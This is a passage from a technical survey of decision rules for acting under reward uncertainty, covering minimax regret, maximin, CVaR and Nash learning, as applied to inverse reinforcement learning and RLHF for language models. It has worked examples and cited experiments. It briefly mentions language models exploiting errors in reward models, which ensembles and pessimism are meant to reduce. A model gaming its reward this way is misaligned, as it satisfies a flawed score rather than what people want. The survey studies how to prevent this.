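| 60% fast, 40% careful | 4.6 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 20% fast, 80% steady | 5.4 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 5.9 |

The steady compromise has a largest regret of 2, which is lower than the 2.4 of the best mixture of fast and careful work. The robot can reduce its largest regret further by mixing some fast work with the compromise. If it works fast a share *q* of the time, its regret is 1 + 3*q* when *w* is 0.3 and 2 − 2*q* when *w* is 0.8. The larger of the two is lowest at *q* = 0.2, where both are 1.6.

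A least favourable prior shows that no other policy has a lower largest regret. This prior puts 40% probability on *w* = 0.3 and 60% on *w* = 0.8. A robot that knew *w* would earn 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.6 on average. Without that knowledge, fast and steady work both average 6 and careful work averages 4, so every policy has an average regret, and therefore a largest regret, of at least 1.6.

Maximin and the expected welfare rule with a uniform prior both choose steady work outright. The minimax regret choice guarantees 0.6 units less than steady work, and its average value under the uniform prior is 0.1 units lower.

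The best mixture has an occupancy of 2 for fast steps and 8 for steady ones, so the robot works fast with 20% probability at every step. Because it makes a new random draw at each step, the actual result tends to be closer to the average than if one draw decided the whole run.

Even so, Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that randomized policies may be hard to explain to the people who must use them, for instance in health care. If the robot isn't allowed to randomize and must treat every step alike, minimax regret selects steady work. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) also rules out randomizing, but considers preparing a few policies instead of one. If the robot's makers prepared both the fast and steady policies and the user could later pick the better one, the largest regret would fall to 1.

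### Fixing the scale

Minimax regret requires limits on the size of the rewards, because multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves optimal behaviour unchanged but multiplies every regret by that constant. If a set contains all positive multiples of its reward functions, a policy's largest regret over the set is either zero or infinite. Even if Boltzmann demonstrations fix the scale, the shaping terms can still be any size, which matters in a new environment.

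*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) therefore says that rewards must be limited somehow, such as by keeping every reward between −1 and 1, but that it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces.

In the robot example, the two weights add up to 1. If we instead scaled both weights so that the larger one was 1, the losses at *w* = 0.3 would grow by more than those at *w* = 0.8. The share of fast work would fall from 20% to about 16%, although the robot would have learned nothing new about its user.

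### Why maximin is easier to compute

For a fixed policy, the total *r*·*x* is linear in the rewards. If 𝓡 is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, the lowest total therefore occurs at one of its corners. Maximin then amounts to maximizing a number *t* subject to *t* ≤ *r*<sub>*k*</sub>·*x* for every corner *r*<sub>*k*</sub>. The balance equations are also linear, so this is a linear programme.

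A polytope can have far too many corners to list. If each of 50 rewards lies in its own interval, there are 2<sup>50</sup> corners, or about a quadrillion. But the agent does not need the list. If the constraints on the rewards are *Cr* ≤ *d*, standard duality theory turns the search for the worst reward into a maximization, and the whole problem becomes

max<sub>*x*,*z*</sub> −*d*·*z*, subject to *C*<sup>T</sup>*z* = −*x*, *z* ≥ 0 and the balance equations.

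The size of this programme grows with the number of constraints rather than the number of corners. The problem is even simpler when each reward has its own separate interval. Because occupancies are never negative, the worst reward function then sets every reward to its lowest value, and the agent can plan for that function alone.

Regret is harder because the benchmark also changes with the reward function. For a fixed *x*, the agent has to find the *r* that maximizes

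max<sub>*y*</sub> *r*·*y* − *r*·*x*.

The first term is the maximum of many linear functions of *r*, so it is convex. Regret still reaches its maximum at a corner, but a corner with higher regret than all its neighbours may not have the highest regret overall. Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

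Working backwards from the last step, as planners often do, does not help here. Regan and Boutilier explain that it would give the adversary too much power, because the adversary could choose a different reward at each step even though the person has a single reward function for all steps.

### Building the list of threats

Regan and Boutilier solve the problem by constraint generation. The agent keeps a short list of threats, each consisting of a reward function and the policy that is best under it, and adds to the list only when it has to:

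1. Start with an arbitrary list, which may be empty.
2. Find the policy *x* whose largest regret on the list is smallest. This is a linear programme.
3. Search the whole set 𝓡 for the reward function and rival that give *x* its largest regret.
4. If that regret is no larger than the one from step 2, stop. Otherwise add the new threat to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 gives a lower bound on the true minimax regret, because the adversary can use only the threats on the list. Step 3 gives an upper bound, because it finds the maximum regret of *x* over all possible threats.

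Suppose the robot's list starts with *w* = 0.8, where fast work is the best policy. Step 2 selects fast work, which has zero regret on the list. Step 3 finds that careful work beats it by 4 units at *w* = 0.3, so the minimax regret is between 0 and 4. Once *w* = 0.3 is also on the list, step 2 selects the mixture with 20% fast work, which has a regret of 1.6 at both values of *w*. Step 3 finds no value of *w* that gives a higher regret, so the algorithm stops.

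Step 3 takes most of the time. Regan and Boutilier write it as a mixed-integer programme, with yes-or-no variables for the rival's action in each situation. They could solve only small problems exactly, but the gap between the two limits shrank quickly in the first few rounds, so an agent that can accept an approximate answer can stop early.

Letting the yes-or-no variables take values in between turns step 3 into a linear programme. The search can then miss the worst threat, so the answer is only a lower limit on the true minimax regret. In randomly generated problems, the resulting error was well under 10% on average, and a problem with 90 situations and 10 actions took less than three seconds.

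### Rivals worth considering

*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) makes step 3 faster by considering only nondominated policies as rivals. A policy is nondominated if it is best for at least one reward function in the set. Excluding all other policies doesn't change the result. The agent can solve a small linear programme for each nondominated policy *y*, maximizing *r*·(*y* − *x*), and then take the largest value. On small random problems, this took about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version.

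Xu and Mannor had already used nondominated policies to write the problem as one large linear programme, and had shown that some mixture of these policies is always a minimax-regret choice. This explains why medium-length answers, which are not best in any state, were a minimax-regret choice only while the assistant had to treat all its users alike. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the linear programme took more than 100 seconds to solve once there were over 1,000 nondominated policies.

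The number of these policies depends mainly on how many separate numbers make up the reward function. When the reward depended on two features, going from 4 situations to 64 raised the average number of policies from about 3 to 11. The next table keeps 64 situations and increases how many numbers make up the reward function.

| Numbers in the reward function | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to find them |
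|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A designer therefore gains more from describing what matters with a few features than from simplifying the environment. When a few features can't capture what matters, an incomplete list of nondominated policies may be enough. Regan and Boutilier found that a small part of the full list often closely approximated minimax regret, and *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* builds the approximation while the agent is still asking the user questions.

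### Competing with the demonstrator

An agent can avoid the hardest part of the calculation by comparing itself with the demonstrator instead of with the best possible policy. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat this as a game. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with non-negative weights *w* that add up to 1. If *μ* holds the discounted feature totals of the agent's policy and *μ*<sub>E</sub> those of the demonstrator, the agent solves

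max<sub>*μ*</sub> min<sub>*w*</sub> *w*·(*μ* − *μ*<sub>E</sub>).

The demonstrator's totals do not depend on *w*, so this is as easy as maximin. It also avoids maximin's difficulty with constants, because they cancel in the subtraction.

The value of this game is never negative. For any given weights, some policy is at least as good as the demonstrator's, and by the minimax theorem for such games, the agent does as well in the worst case as if it had seen the weights before choosing.

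The agent can also do better than the demonstrator. An earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng is designed to match the demonstrator's feature totals, so its performance stays close to hers even when hers is poor. Suppose the robot's demonstrator works fast half the time, works carefully 40% of the time and idles the remaining 10%. Her totals are 5 for speed and 4 for care. If the robot works fast 10% of the time and steadily otherwise, its totals are 6.4 and 5.4. It beats her by 1.4 units whatever the weights are, and no policy guarantees a larger margin.

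Over the range from 0.3 to 0.8, that policy's largest regret is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the minimax-regret policy. The difference is small here, but a policy that beats a poor demonstrator by a wide margin can still be far from the best policy. A minimax-regret policy, however, can do worse than the demonstrator under some reward functions.

Syed and Schapire solve the game with a method much like the Hedge algorithm described earlier, applied to the feature weights. In each round, the agent finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst compared with the demonstrator. The final policy is a random choice among the policies found in these rounds. With *k* features, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to ln *k*, compared with *k* ln *k* for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If there is no demonstrator, setting *μ*<sub>E</sub>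 to zero gives the maximin policy.

The guarantee depends on knowing which features the user likes. If the user dislikes speed, an agent that assumes a positive weight on it may do worse than the person it learned from. The agent can allow for either preference by adding a reversed copy of each feature, but then it can no longer assume that more of any feature is better.

### Averages and tails

An agent with a prior over the reward functions in the set doesn't need to search for the worst one. Lazzati and Metelli show that it can plan for the average reward function under that prior. For the robot with a uniform prior, that means planning for *w* = 0.55.

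They also show that a prior that looks neutral about rewards may not be neutral about behaviour. If *w* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, careful work has a 40% chance of being best, fast work 40% and steady work only 20%. Lazzati and Metelli propose priors under which an optimal demonstrator is equally likely to follow any policy that doesn't randomize, and derive formulas for the resulting average reward. Their priors remove this bias, but treating those policies as equally likely is also an assumption.

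Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, look for a middle way between the average and the worst case. Their agent maximizes

*λ* × E[*ψ*] + (1 − *λ*) × CVaR<sub>*α*</sub>[*ψ*],

where *ψ* is the policy's total reward and *λ* lies between 0 and 1. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst cases, which together have a probability of 1 − *α*. With *α* = 0.95, for example, it averages over the worst 5%. Setting *λ* to 1 gives the expected welfare rule, and lowering it gives the tail more influence.

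Suppose the robot assigns an 80% chance to *w* being 0.8 and a 20% chance to it being 0.3. Fast work then averages 7 overall but 3 in the worst 10% of cases, while steady work yields 6 in both. Fast work is better if 7*λ* + 3(1 − *λ*) exceeds 6, which happens when *λ* is above 0.75.

Brown and colleagues show that this problem is also a linear programme, even though the agent may consider thousands of sampled reward functions. They tested the method on a problem in which a factory decides when to replace parts in ageing machines. Leaving a machine alone was cheap on average but carried a small risk of very high costs, which grew with the machine's age. The agent that maximized the average never replaced anything. The agent that optimized only for the worst 1% of cases always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Agents that gave weight to both greatly reduced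 losses in the worst cases for a small rise in average cost.

The cautious choice depends on what *ψ* measures, as their second test shows. A demonstrator crossed a grid and avoided red cells, but her route did not show how bad those cells were or what to do in a corner where the shortest way out was through red. With *λ* = 0, when *ψ* measured the agent's total reward, the agent took a short cut through one red cell, because the ordinary cells might be bad too and the long way round crossed more of them. When *ψ* measured the agent's reward minus the demonstrator's, the agent avoided red cells entirely.

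Both versions did better than two earlier methods when Brown and colleagues evaluated them across the reward functions to which the agent gave some probability. This confirms that the optimization works, but not that the probabilities were right, and the tail may depend heavily on parts of the prior that no demonstration can correct. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to problems with continuous situations and actions, such as robot control, where the linear programme is impractical.

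### Several imperfect demonstrators

The set of possible rewards has to come from somewhere, and often no demonstrator is good enough to treat as optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only a limit *ε*<sub>*k*</sub> on how much each demonstrator *k* loses. Their set contains every reward function for which

max<sub>*y*</sub> *r*·*y* − *r*·*x*<sub>*k*</sub> ≤ *ε*<sub>*k*</sub> for every demonstrator *k*.

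These conditions define a polytope, so the methods above apply. Kim and colleagues fix the scale of the rewards by requiring them to be non-negative and to add up to 1.

The robot's range for *w* could have come from two such demonstrators, neither of whom has to be close to optimal. Suppose one always works fast and gets at most 4 units less than the best policy would. Careful work is then worth at most 4 units more than fast work, so 10(1 − *w*) − 10*w* ≤ 4 and *w* is at least 0.3. If the other always works carefully and gets at most 6 units less than the best policy would, then *w* is at most 0.8 by the same reasoning.

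The limits have to be right, though. If the developers wrongly decided that the fast demonstrator loses at most 2, they would conclude that *w* is at least 0.4. Minimax regret would then raise the share of fast work from 20% to 50%, and the largest regret would be calculated as 1. If *w* were really 0.3, the actual regret would be 2.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such limits may be unavailable in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking the results.

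If the limits are correct, adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if no demonstrator performs well. This requires that, for every badly wrong reward function, some demonstrator's limit is tight enough to exclude it.

The remaining reward functions may still include useless ones, such as one that values everything equally. Kim and colleagues reduce this ambiguity with extra constraints, for instance by penalizing reward functions that make actions nobody took look optimal. They then select the reward function that puts the demonstrators' average reward furthest above that of a baseline policy assumed to be much worse.

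This method excludes constant rewards, but it can still select the wrong reward from the set. Suppose the baseline robot works fast 40% of the time and idles otherwise. The gap between the demonstrators and the baseline is then 5 − 4*w*, which is largest at *w* = 0.3. The method would select that value, and the robot would always work carefully and risk a regret of 6. If the baseline worked carefully 40% of the time instead, the method would select *w* = 0.8 and the robot would always work fast. No published study applies minimax regret to the sets that Kim and colleagues derive, but the sets' linear form would allow it.

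Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that carry the agent to another cell. In one series of tests, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and in another, each knew a single, different portal. They compared the method with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits one reward function to all the demonstrations together. The table shows how much lower the truly optimal policy scored on the learned reward than the best policy for that reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

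| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second series is more impressive because nobody in it knew more than 5% of the portals. But the scores do not show how well an agent trained on the learned reward would perform, because a reward function that valued everything equally would get a perfect score of zero.

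Kim and colleagues partly address this in a test with the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The tasks required chains of calls to five arithmetic tools, and each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The learned model ranked the correct answer above one with at most one mistake 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. A constant reward would score 50%, and the maximum-entropy method averaged 32% because it learned to favour the mistakes that most demonstrators made. Kim and colleagues did not train a policy on these rewards.

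## What has been tried with language models?

Developers who train language models on human comparisons usually fit one reward function and treat it as what people want. Researchers have tried alternatives that resemble maximin, expected welfare and minimax regret. But no published study appears to have trained a language model to minimize its largest regret over all the preferences that fit the comparisons.

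### From comparisons to a trained model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure. People see two answers to a prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward function *r* with the Bradley–Terry model, which applies Boltzmann noise to pairs of answers:

P(*y* preferred to *y*′) = logistic(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)).

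Finally, they train the language model's policy *π* to maximize

E[*r*(*y*)] − *κ* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>ref</sub>),

where *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, a copy from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and *κ* sets the penalty for moving. If training worked perfectly, the result would be

*π*(*y*) ∝ *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*κ*).

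Suppose 60% of votes favour a full answer over a brief one, and the reference model gives each half the time. The fitted reward for the full answer is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The trained model gives the full answer 60% of the time with *κ* = 1 and 98% of the time with *κ* = 0.1.

### What anonymous comparisons leave open

Training can move a model towards answers that were rare or absent in the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that errors in the learned reward may be large for these answers, so a reward function that predicts new comparisons well can still produce a bad policy. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting comparisons of the new answers. However, if the comparisons are anonymous, collecting more of them does not show developers how strongly people care.

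*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and its developers ask users whether they want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else.

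For illustration, suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit each from seeing the information and the other 20% gain *v* units each. If nobody makes mistakes, 80% vote against the information whatever *v* is. The average benefit of showing it is 0.2*v* − 0.8, which is +1.2 if *v* is 10 and −0.4 if *v* is 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the correct ranking by average welfare from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

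We saw earlier that mistakes can reveal how strongly people care. But *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that pooling the votes hides much of this information. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reliability *β* is 4.6, so someone with the strongest possible preference picks their preferred answer 99% of the time. An even vote between full and brief answers could come from people who are all indifferent. It could also come from a population in which 30.5% prefer full answers by 1 unit and the rest prefer brief ones by 0.2. Full answers would then be better by 0.17 units on average. If the two groups' tastes were reversed, the vote would still be even, but brief answers would be better by the same amount.

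No published study turns such votes into minimax-regret shares, but the earlier formula *u*/(*u* + *l*) applies to them. For each vote, the table gives the widest compatible range and the share of full answers that minimizes the largest regret.

| Votes for full answers | Contrast if nobody makes mistakes | Share of full answers | Contrast if *β* = 4.6 | Share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
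| 50% | −0.50 to +0.50 | 50% | −0.20 to +0.20 | 50% |
| 55% | −0.45 to +0.55 | 55% | −0.11 to +0.28 | 71% |
| 60% | −0.40 to +0.60 | 60% | −0.03 to +0.36 | 92% |
| 65% | −0.35 to +0.65 | 65% | +0.05 to +0.44 | 100% |

If voters make no mistakes, the minimax-regret share equals the vote share. When 60% vote for full answers, the contrast could be as high as 0.6, if those voters care as much as possible and the others hardly at all, or as low as −0.4, if the reverse is true. With *β* = 4.6, once full answers win about 62% of the vote, they are better in every population that fits the votes. This conclusion assumes that all voters are equally reliable, have the same maximum stake, and see everything relevant in the answers.

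Different data could narrow these ranges. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons from each person can reveal how preferences vary across a population, if those preferences meet certain structural conditions. Asking people to choose the best of three answers or recording how long they take to decide can also help.

### How one reward function combines disagreements

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people disagree, a single Bradley–Terry reward function ranks answers by their Borda score, given unlimited data and no restriction on the reward function. An answer's Borda score is the average share of votes it wins against the other answers.

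Suppose 60% of people rank brief answers first, full ones second and very long ones last. The other 40% rank full answers first, very long ones second and brief ones last. Brief answers win 60% of the votes against each alternative, so their score is 0.6. Full answers win 40% against brief ones and 100% against very long ones, so their score is 0.7. Full answers get the highest reward, although a majority prefers brief ones. If developers left very long answers out of the comparisons, brief answers would get the higher reward. Minimax regret has a similar weakness, as we saw earlier.

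*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats such departures from majority preference as a defect. That is debatable, because a majority vote can reduce average welfare, as in the Pell Grant example. A reward function is harder to defend if it changes because the comparisons contain several paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry rewards have this problem, and that giving less weight to answers with many near-copies can fix it if developers can measure how similar answers are. They also describe a proof that a reward function with a restricted form can rank two answers in the opposite order from every voter.

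### Which rule does each method resemble?

| What training tries to maximize or minimize | Closest decision rule | What the average or worst case covers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score from several reward models | Expected welfare | The fitted reward models |
| Highest minimum score from several reward models | Maximin | The fitted reward models, separately for each answer |
| Highest reward for the worst-off group | Maximin | Groups of people |
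| Smallest worst-case regret near a learned reward | Minimax regret | Rewards close to the learned one |
| Highest win rate against the strongest rival | Maximin | Rival policies |

None of these methods starts from the full identified set, so the resemblance is looser than the names of the rules suggest.

### Pessimistic reward models

Developers often fit several reward models to the same kind of data and give an answer less credit when the models disagree. They hope to stop the language model from exploiting one reward model's errors. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several versions of this idea come from one formula:

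−*k* ln E[exp(−*r*/*k*)].

The expectation is over the reward models. The result approaches their average score as *k* grows and their lowest score as *k* approaches zero.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give one answer a score of 3 and the other two give it −2, while all ten give a second answer a score of 1. The first answer averages 2, so it ranks higher under averaging. With *k* = 5 it gets 1.52 and still ranks higher, but with *k* = 1 it gets −0.42 and falls below the second answer. A common shortcut subtracts the variance divided by 2*k* from the average. With *k* = 0.4, the shortcut gives the first answer −3, which is lower than any model's score for it.

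According to Hahami and colleagues, pessimism reduced the exploitation of reward errors in earlier experiments. They also cite evidence that using the reward models' lowest score can do worse than averaging their scores when there are few models or the models make similar mistakes. For example, reward models fitted to the same anonymous votes may all miss a minority's strong preference, and their agreement would then be weak evidence of what people want.

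Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of scores to each answer to represent disagreement that would remain with unlimited data. They tested this on data that combined comparisons from two sets of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness, without recording which question each rater had answered. They then checked whether each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

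| Reward model | Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row scores each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution. Helpful but harmful answers score low because the raters' two standards conflict. This method would also penalize the Pell Grant information if it divided opinion, even if the information did far more good than harm. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot on them.

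### Minimizing worst-case regret

The closest work to minimax regret is by Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They start with a learned reward for each answer and suppose that the true rewards may differ from it by a total of at most *b*. If the policy gives answer *i* with probability *π*<sub>*i*</sub>, its largest regret is

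*b* + max<sub>*i*</sub>(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *bπ*<sub>*i*</sub>) − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *π*<sub>*i*</sub>*r*<sub>*i*</sub>.

In the worst case, the whole error is in one answer, which has a high learned reward but which the model rarely gives.

For example, suppose three answers have learned rewards of 2, 1.6 and 0, and *b* is 1. The first answer could be better than the second by up to 1.4 or worse by up to 0.6, so the minimax-regret policy gives the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30%. It never gives the third because its learned reward is too low. A policy that maximizes the lowest possible reward over the same set would split evenly between the first two answers, even though the first has a higher learned reward. As *b* grows, the minimax-regret policy approaches equal probabilities for all possible answers, so developers need a credible limit on the error.

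A language model has too many possible answers for this calculation. Wang and colleagues approximate it by sampling a group of answers and adding a bonus to the rewards of some of them. They increase *b* as the model moves away from the reference model. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, using one reward model for training and another to judge the results. The table shows each method's largest improvement according to the second reward model, averaged over five runs.

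| Method | Largest improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| Standard training (GRPO) | 1.27 |
| Standard training (PPO) | 1.20 |
| Several reward models, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

A simpler version of the regret method, without the growing *b* and with a bonus for only one answer in each group, reached 1.17. The results therefore depend on the details of the approximation as well as the choice of rule. People did not judge the answers, and the second reward model may share some errors with the first.

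The set of rewards in this study also differs from an identified set. It contains every reward close enough to the learned one, even if it doesn't fit the votes, and leaves out distant rewards that fit them equally well. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "regret" in yet another sense, to model how people judge answers, much as Knox and colleagues do.

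### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward function cannot represent diverse preferences adequately. Their method fits a separate reward function *r*<sub>*g*</sub> to each group *g* and chooses the policy that solves

max<sub>*π*</sub> min<sub>*g*</sub> {E[*r*<sub>*g*</sub>(*y*)] − *κ* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>ref</sub>)}.

They tested it with GPT-2 and the larger model Tulu2-7B, and report that it works well when preferences are diverse.

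The rule can leave a large majority much worse off. Suppose 95% of users gain 20 units from full answers and nothing from brief ones, while the other 5% have the opposite preference. Without the penalty term, the rule gives each style half the time, and everyone gets 10 units on average. Giving everyone full answers would raise the average to 19 units but leave the minority with nothing. A planner might accept the lower average for the sake of fairness. That choice is a judgement about how to weigh groups whose preferences are known, whereas maximin over an identified set is a way to choose without knowing exactly what people want.

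Like other uses of maximin, the method depends on where each reward function's zero point is set. Subtracting 20 units from every reward in the minority's function would not change the votes it predicts, but the method would then give everyone brief answers.

Small groups provide little data, which makes their rewards hard to estimate. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments with film reviews, in which the majority liked positive reviews and the minority liked concise ones. The minority's results came close to the majority's only when the minority made up about 20% of the population. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the earlier method as suboptimal for both groups when the minority is small.

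Their alternative assumes that every group's reward combines the same underlying traits with different weights, so data from the majority help estimate the minority's reward. In tests on reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, it raised the win rate by up to 20% over the earlier method. It keeps the same max-min objective, so the majority may still have to give up a lot. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing several objectives can make training unstable, and that fitting several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation.

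### Mixed answers from a game

Nash learning from human feedback does not reduce the votes to one score per answer. It looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

max<sub>*π*</sub> min<sub>*π*′</sub> P(an answer from *π* beats one from *π*′).

For a single prompt with a short list of answers, and without a penalty for leaving the reference model, the solution is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. It can return a mixture when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose people rank three lengths of answer as follows:

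| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Brief | Medium | Full |
| 35% | Medium | Full | Brief |
| 25% | Full | Brief | Medium |

Brief answers beat medium ones with 65% of the votes, medium answers beat full ones with 75%, and full answers beat brief ones with 60%. If the model always gave answers of the same length, a majority would prefer another length. The maximal lottery gives brief answers 50% of the time, medium ones 20% and full ones 30%, and on average no alternative wins more than half the votes against it.

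Two answers can't form a cycle, so the rule always gives the one with more votes. If full answers won 55% of the vote, everyone would get them, including the 45% who prefer the other style. In the earlier table, minimax regret would give full answers 55% or 71% of the time, because it also guards against the possibility that the minority cares more. Nash learning would likewise never show the Pell Grant information.

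Even so, Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee of one kind. They measure a method by its distortion, the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare that the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. Distortion resembles maximum regret, but it divides where regret subtracts, so it needs a meaningful zero for each person's rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the distortion of Nash learning is at most

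(*β*/2) × (1 + e<sup>−*β*</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−*β*</sup>).

For *β* = 4.6 this is about 2.35, so Nash learning achieves at least about 43% of the best possible average. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a better ratio when there are many possible answers. The guarantee gets worse as people become more reliable, because their votes then show less about how strongly they care.

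Standard training has a weaker guarantee. Without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, its distortion is at most the square of the same expression, or about 5.5 for *β* = 4.6. When training limits how far the model can move from the reference, distortion can grow exponentially with *β*.

The proof uses three answers, A, B and C. Almost everyone likes C best and A a little, while a tiny minority likes only B. Most comparisons involve C, and the minority's strong votes make B look slightly better against C than A does. But the reference model almost never gives C, and the limit prevents training from making C common. Training therefore moves the model from A to B, and almost everyone gets an answer that is worth nothing to them.

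In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply that such extreme losses come from comparing answers that the reference model rarely gives. They study a version of standard training that limits the size of the rewards. If the comparisons use the same mix of answers as the reference model, this method's distortion grows only in proportion to *β*, like that of Nash learning. They conclude that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch between the two mixes is extreme. For developers, comparing answers that their model actually gives may therefore matter as much as changing the training objective.

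### Do varied answers amount to splitting users?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two users who send the same prompt can get different answers. Because this happens separately for each user, varied answers can amount to a fractional allocation across a large group. Giving users two paraphrases of the same brief answer is not a hedge, because each user would value them equally, whether they prefer short or long answers.

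The proportions also have to suit the ambiguity. In the earlier example with *κ* = 1, the trained model gives full answers 60% of the time, which happens to be the minimax-regret share if voters make no mistakes. That match depends on the reference model giving both styles equally often. If it gave brief answers 90% of the time, the trained model would give full ones only 14% of the time after the same votes. Developers usually choose *κ* to limit how far the trained model drifts from the reference model, and neither *κ* nor the reference model measures how much is at stake for each group.

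Halpern and colleagues report that strong optimization often makes answers less varied and amplifies majority views. One remedy they describe is to fit several reward functions whose combined choices match the pooled votes, then draw from the corresponding policies. If the model draws one policy for each user, her answers have a consistent style, but it may suit her badly every time. If it draws again for each message, she gets the style she prefers some of the time. Asking her to compare a few answers could be better than either.

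Variation in a model's answers is only a loss when one answer is at least as good for everyone. For example, a model that sometimes gives the wrong maximum safe dose of a medicine is making errors, not hedging between preferences.
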